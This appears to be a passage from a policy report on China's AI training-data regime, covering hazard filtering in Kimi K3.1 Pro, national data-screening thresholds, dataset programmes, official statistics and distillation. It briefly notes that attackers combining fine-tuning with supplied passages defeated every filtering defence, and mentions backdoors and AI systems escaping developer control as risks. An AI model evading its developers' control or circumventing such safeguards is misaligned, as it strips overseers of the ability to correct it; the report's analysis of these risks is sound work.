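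This is among the cleanest results on the subject, but it is narrow. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage, so a model with a search tool could look up what had been removed from its training data. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. No defence worked when an attacker combined further training with supplied passages. Virology questions are also only a proxy for the ability to help somebody make a weapon, which takes practical skill as well as knowledge.

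Moonshot, a Beijing AI company, used the same idea on a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The model is an upgrade of Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to worries that more autonomous AI would make hacking much easier. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the training text and the environments in which the model practises tasks, so developers evidently have to curate both.

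*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The older K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement the upgrade would otherwise have made over K3.

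Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would push the limit of what open models can do in cyberattacks. By its own measure it succeeded, since DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The filtered model also remained strong at ordinary work, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Constantin gives no coding score for the unfiltered version, so it is unclear how much general ability the filtering removed.

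The results probably differ from those of the biology experiment because the hazards are of different kinds. Facts about viruses appear in a fairly distinct set of documents. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at programming. Filtering looks promising for dangers that depend on specialized knowledge, but much less so for those that come from a general skill.

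### China's rules on training data

Chinese regulators also treat the content of training data as a matter of *anquan*, but with other hazards in mind. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services set the legal duties. According to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Article 7 governs where training data comes from, Articles 4 and 7 govern what it contains, and Article 8 governs how people label it.

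A national standard turns these duties into numbers. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It is meant mainly for public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the process by which providers register them. The main thresholds are these:

| Stage | Sample | Threshold |
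|---|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source | Random sample | Reject the source if over 5% is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| After collecting from it | Random sample | Don't train on it if over 5% is |
| Manual check of the training data | At least 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Automated check of the training data | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
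| Check of the model's answers | At least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |

Providers must also filter all their data before training, using keywords, classifiers or human review. They need several sources for each language and, if they use foreign data, a reasonable mix of domestic and foreign data. They need consent to use personal information and contracts for data they buy. If a seller can't vouch for the source, quality and safety of a dataset, they must not use it. That last rule gives data holders and brokers another reason to keep proper records, which suits the NDA's plans for a data market.

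The standard's appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", among them subversion, separatism, the promotion of terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine. "Illegal and unhealthy" content refers mainly to the first 29. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, judged that a 2024 draft focused primarily on content the Communist Party finds objectionable. That description fits the political items well, but the protections for privacy and against discrimination would be familiar in many countries.

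None of the 31 items specifically mentions help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or an AI system that escapes its developers' control. The general items on national security, health and illegal content could cover some of these. Separate provisions deal with hidden backdoors and attacks on the model itself. But a scientific paper on how bird flu spreads between mammals would probably pass because it does not promote terrorism or defame anyone, even though it is the kind of document O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove.

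Percentage thresholds also work better for common problems than for rare ones. Suppose one document in 100,000 explains how to make a virus more infectious. A sample of 4,000 would contain no such document about 96% of the time, even though a corpus of a billion documents would contain 10,000 of them. The rule that providers filter everything is more useful here, because they could add such hazards to the keyword lists and classifiers they already run. CSET's editors doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

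More recent measures have not filled this gap. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to developing training data, computing power, ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, as Jin Xin (2026) reported in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*. These are general aims. The NDA's June 2026 plan promises more data supply and trade, better dataset management and better data ethics, according to MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026).

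InternetUA reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls to address hacking. They would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict the export of tools that find software flaws automatically. The controls would apply only to exports and would not require Chinese developers to leave anything out of a training run. Moonshot decided on its own to make the cuts to K3.1 Pro.

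## Official figures, surveys and China's competitive position

Chinese researchers outside the NDA have also concluded that a lack of training data holds back the country's AI. In *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, the political scientist Lin Tao (2025) describes Chinese training data as low in quality, small in quantity and widely scattered. He lists data, along with computing power, talent and funding, as a cause of the gap between Chinese models and the best foreign ones, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

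### Chinese text on the web

Wang and Zhi report that 1.3% of the world's websites are in Chinese, down from 4.3% in 2013, and about 60% are in English. Chinese text makes up 4.8% of Common Crawl. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, has about one open dataset in Chinese for every nine in English.

These figures are shares, which can fall even as the amount of Chinese text grows. If 4.8% held across the 250 billion pages that Wang and Zhi say Common Crawl has saved, the archive would contain about 12 billion Chinese pages, including duplicates and spam. Chinese developers also train on English text. Wang and Zhi accept that machine translation can partly fill the gap in factual knowledge. They worry more about values, because they expect models trained mainly on English sources to reflect Western ways of thinking. That may matter a great deal to the Chinese government,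 but it wouldn't make a model worse at mathematics or programming.

Much of the missing text is inside mobile apps. As some 900 million Chinese internet users moved to apps, app companies cut links with the open web to keep data from rivals. Many apps block outside search engines or show nothing to visitors without an account. China also had no long-running archive like Common Crawl, so many old pages have disappeared. Libraries have digitised less than 30% of the country's roughly 200,000 classical titles. Local governments had 243 open-data portals by July 2024, up from three in 2012, but Wang and Zhi found that the files were often small, coarse or out of date, and that some vanished without explanation. The state can improve its own libraries and portals fairly directly, but it has much less control over the apps, whose owners profit from restricting access.

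### Commercial habits, rules and closed files

Lin partly blames business. Large platforms prefer low-risk projects, and investors press start-ups for quick returns, so neither platforms nor start-ups have much reason to spend years building original data. Data can also lose its value when methods change, which complicates any policy of stockpiling it in advance. Some Chinese self-driving companies switched to end-to-end models, in which one network turns sensor readings into driving decisions, and found that only about 2% of their old road-test data was still usable.

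Regulation adds to the cost. Chinese copyright law generally requires permission before use, and its 13 exceptions don't clearly cover model training. Small firms struggle to meet vague rules on anonymizing personal data, and anonymization can spoil images and video for training. Lin wants looser control over what goes into models and stricter control over how people use them, which would mean relaxing some of the national standard's checks on training data.

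Lin also criticises how local governments release public data. Each sets its own prices and rules, which he compares to independent toll booths on a motorway. One data exchange lists only datasets that pass a compliance review and requires every trade to have a specified use. Other exchanges make companies deposit their data first, which deters them. Lin therefore agrees with Liu that data supply is a problem, but some of the obstacles he describes are in markets that officials built to solve it.

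### The dataset programme

The NDA has responded by promoting high-quality datasets industry by industry. In August 2025 it issued guidelines for building them, and a national committee issued technical standards. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, reports that these datasets are officially defined as processed data that developers can use directly to train models and that improves the models' performance. The standards list five marks of quality: large scale, robust security, a "correct" viewpoint, good results and wide application. The content rules exclude anything that violates "socialist core values", so a dataset can fail for reasons unrelated to model performance.

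The NDA then worked with 26 government departments to choose 104 pilot cases, led by major companies in each industry, according to the World Internet Conference. On 29 April 2026, the NDA began a trial of a national platform where suppliers list datasets, users search for them and officials monitor their construction. Holders can keep their data and share only the catalogue.

The plan for industry datasets followed on 8 June. *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) lists its six actions. The measures in the table come from the April draft, *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (National Data Administration, 2026).

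| Action | Main measures in the draft |
|---|---|
| Strengthen foundations and expand capacity | List existing data and unmet demand; have leading firms open datasets to their industries; build datasets from public data; add simulated data for robots |
| Tackle labelling | Let models label first and people check; register industry experts as labellers; extend trials beyond seven cities |
| Improve quality and efficiency | Write national standards; judge datasets partly by feedback from models; make one evaluation valid nationwide |
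| Support applications | Start from a practical use; build demonstration projects; use the data that applications generate to improve models |
| Manage datasets | Run the national platform; clarify property rights; widen fair use under copyright; set ethical rules |
| Create value | Have state bodies and model developers buy data; trade datasets on exchanges; accept them as collateral for loans |

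The draft's goals for the end of 2028 are vague, calling only for "a number of" datasets, companies and standards. The proposal to judge datasets by their effect on models is more useful, because published results would show whether the programme works. The copyright proposal would address one of Lin's complaints.

The final plan covers 19 sectors and five newer fields, such as robotics and self-driving. Hoffman's list of the sectors includes social credit, which was not in the April draft. She sees the programme as a means of political control as well as economic development, since data exchanges log every transaction and must give data to the security services on demand. Her evidence is the wording of plans and laws, which shows what the system would permit but not how officials will use it. The system may well put off companies that already hesitate to share their data.

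On 20 October 2026 the government added China National Data Group to the programme. It is the hundredth state-owned enterprise under direct central control, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). Its founders include the State Council, the three big telecoms operators and the two main power-grid companies. Its general manager is Chen Ronghui, who explained authorised operation to reporters in 2024 as Liu's deputy. It might remove some of Lin's toll booths, and it might also become a larger version of the gatekeeper that worried critics of local operators, but it is too new for anyone to tell.

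### Counting datasets and tokens

Official counts of high-quality datasets have risen quickly. The June 2025 figure comes from Hoffman, the end-of-2025 figure from People's Daily, the June 2026 figure from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), and the latest figure from GDN Online (2026). The last column shows the average volume per dataset.

| Date | Datasets | Volume (petabytes) | Average size (terabytes) |
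|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 35,000 | over 400 | 11 |
| End of 2025 | over 100,000 | over 890 | 9 |
| End of June 2026 | about 120,000 | over 1,565 | 13 |
| August 2026 | over 126,000 | over 1,815 | 14 |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes, and 890 petabytes is about 310 times the digital holdings of China's National Library. Very little of this can be text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the world's usable stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, which would fill only 1.2 petabytes at roughly four bytes a token. Most of the volume must be images, video, sensor readings and similar data. An hour of film can take up more storage than a shelf of books, even if a model learns less from it.

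The number of datasets almost tripled in the second half of 2025. *深化数据资源开发利用 促进数据资源价值释放* (Liao, 2025) reports a survey in which the number grew by 27.4% in 2024, an increase the survey attributed to data-technology firms. The two figures may cover different groups, but a near-tripling in six months suggests that officials were finding and registering existing datasets as well as getting new ones built.

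These datasets all improve models by the official definition, but the totals don't include test results or show how many datasets are available to developers outside the organisations that hold them. 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that just over 1,700 datasets, about 1.3% of the total, were published on the national platform between April and August. Holders may offer others elsewhere, but the construction of datasets still seems to have progressed much further than their circulation, which Liu considered the harder half of the policy.

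The other headline number is the count of tokens China's models process each day, which rose from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026. The count measures use, not training, so a change in the type of use can raise it enormously. An agent that rereads 50,000 tokens of files at each of 20 steps processes a million tokens on one task, while a short question to a chatbot may take a few hundred.

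According to the World Internet Conference, Liu also said that some model companies had recently earned more in 20 days than in all of 2025. Revenue is better evidence that customers value the models, but it has the same limitation, since better algorithms, cheaper computing or a good product could all have produced it. Showing that the datasets contributed would require a controlled comparison like Meituan's.

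### The national data survey

The NDA's annual survey covers far more than AI. The 2024 edition had 14,400 valid responses, according to the national survey working group's *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*. The 2025 edition estimates that China produced 52.26 zettabytes of data that year, up 27.28% from the year before and 27.44% of the world total, according to Qiu's (2026) *我国数据生产总量占全球超27%*. A zettabyte is a million petabytes, so the 890 petabytes of high-quality datasets at the end of 2025 equaled less than 1/50,000 of the data produced that year.

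Most of the data China produced in 2025 is never available for training. CCTV News reported that the total was nearly 30 times the storage capacity of all the country's computing centres. Just over half of it, 26.92 zettabytes, came from system software and AI, according to Xinhua's *China's 2025 data production hits 52.26 zettabytes* (2026). Greater use of AI therefore raises the total, whether or not the added data is worth training on. The official size of the data industry, 6.78 trillion yuan in 2025, has a similar flaw because it includes AI applications and token services.

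The survey's figures on access are more relevant to Liu's policy. In 2025 the volume of public data that governments opened rose by 31.71%, and the volume under authorised operation rose by 53.96%. Companies' sales of data products and services rose by 39.8%. These increases are in the direction Liu wanted, but Qiu's report gives no starting levels, so they could be small in absolute terms.

In the 2024 survey, about 66% of leading industrial companies and 30% of data-technology firms had bought data at some point. Liao's examples are an iron-ore price index that helped a materials company schedule production and consumer records that helped retailers forecast demand. There is a working market for data, but not necessarily for training data, since only about 10% of companies were using large models.

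### Complaints from the industry

At a WAIC forum on 20 July 2026, Li Sun of a state telecoms research institute said that 78% of data suppliers had turned to industry datasets, but that data, models and applications were still developing separately. Cao Jianjun, a military researcher, said that people badly underestimated how hard it is to control data quality and badly overestimated the progress of data governance. Yicai's *2026WAIC高质量数据集与AI编程实践创新论坛举行* (2026) reports both remarks. The forum's host had an interest in hearing about such problems because it sells software for them, but neither speaker worked for it.

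*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ran Guo heard much the same at other sessions that month. Speakers told her that the quantity of data was less of a bottleneck than the difficulty of combining it, because ownership, format and labelling differ between organisations. Several argued against building any dataset before finding a use for it. Guo also visited a "trusted data space", a secure room where companies can build products from one another's data without taking copies away. The technology existed, but companies were reluctant to contribute their important data.

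The NDA itself now describes demand in similar terms. People's Daily reported that officials at a meeting in Xiamen on 10 November 2026 said model developers now ask whether there is enough of the right, high-quality data, rather than whether data exists. They also wanted experts to label the steps of a task as well as its result. By that account, the number of datasets is a poor measure of whether developers are getting what they need.

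The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of dataset requests published in June, gives a better idea of what data is needed. The requests include first-person video of hands handling objects, three-dimensional engineering designs, and recordings from robot grippers that combine images, depth and force. One entry requires labels to be 99% accurate.

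### Data, chips and distillation

Wang and Zhi cite a Stanford count of foundation models released in 2023, which lists 109 from American organisations and 20 from Chinese ones. By mid-2026, the gap in quality was a few months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, includes the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z AI and MiniMax among the open-weight developers close behind the frontier.

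Estimates of the lag depend on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may have tuned open models to the public benchmarks, or some of the public questions may have got into the training data. These comparisons leave out closed Chinese models, so they measure China's position only roughly.

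A lag of four months, or even ten, makes it unlikely that a shortage of Chinese text was crippling the best laboratories. Chinese web pages did not become plentiful in those years, so developers evidently found enough material in English, code, synthetic data or the outputs of other models. The timing also gives little reason to credit the dataset programme. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score for model ability, yaroslavvb shows the lag peaking at nearly ten months in December 2024 and shrinking to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Much of the official growth in datasets came after the first Chinese advances, and no developer has publicly traced its progress to the datasets.

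Computing power appears to limit China's frontier AI development more than data does. Engineers at WAIC told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the international leaders, and that Chinese laboratories still did most frontier training on advanced Nvidia-type hardware through partners abroad. Adapting models to Chinese chips also took up engineers' time. When Graylin asked what Chinese companies wanted from the United States, they named removal from sanctions lists and access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, rather than data. But Washington controls access to the chips and cannot provide Chinese data such as hospital records, so these requests identify real constraints without showing how they compare with a shortage of data.

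Better algorithms presumably explain part of the progress, since Chinese developers have had to get more from less hardware. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it came from distillation instead. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

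The most detailed account is Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), for which reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements, and company and government documents. They found increasingly sophisticated methods of distillation and concluded that it could weaken the effect of US limits on chip sales. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sources have an interest in the question, because the official is defending US policy and the others have reputations to protect. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not that it is decisive.

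Distillation complicates Liu's argument. A stronger model's answers are very good training data, so the success of distillation supports his view that data matters. But this data comes from American companies, not Chinese ministries, and is a product of the computing power those companies used to build their models. It partly replaces chips that Chinese developers can't buy, which a larger supply of bus records or court files would not do.

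General benchmarks are a poor test of the NDA's main aim, which is to improve AI in particular industries. China's data advantage looks most plausible in medicine. One company told Graylin that it had free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year and more than 4,000 types of test, and he knew of nothing comparable in the United States or the European Union. The president of Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai presented a model that predicts serious heart problems over the next decade. It was built from a 15-year study of 150,000 people, for which the hospital began collecting data long before the NDA existed. Given one person who will have such problems and one who won't, the model ranks their risks correctly about 78% of the time.

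Data alone hasn't made medical AI tools commercially viable. Practitioners told Guo that the tools mostly save money and bring hospitals little new income, so developers have to persuade the public insurance system that their products cut its total costs.
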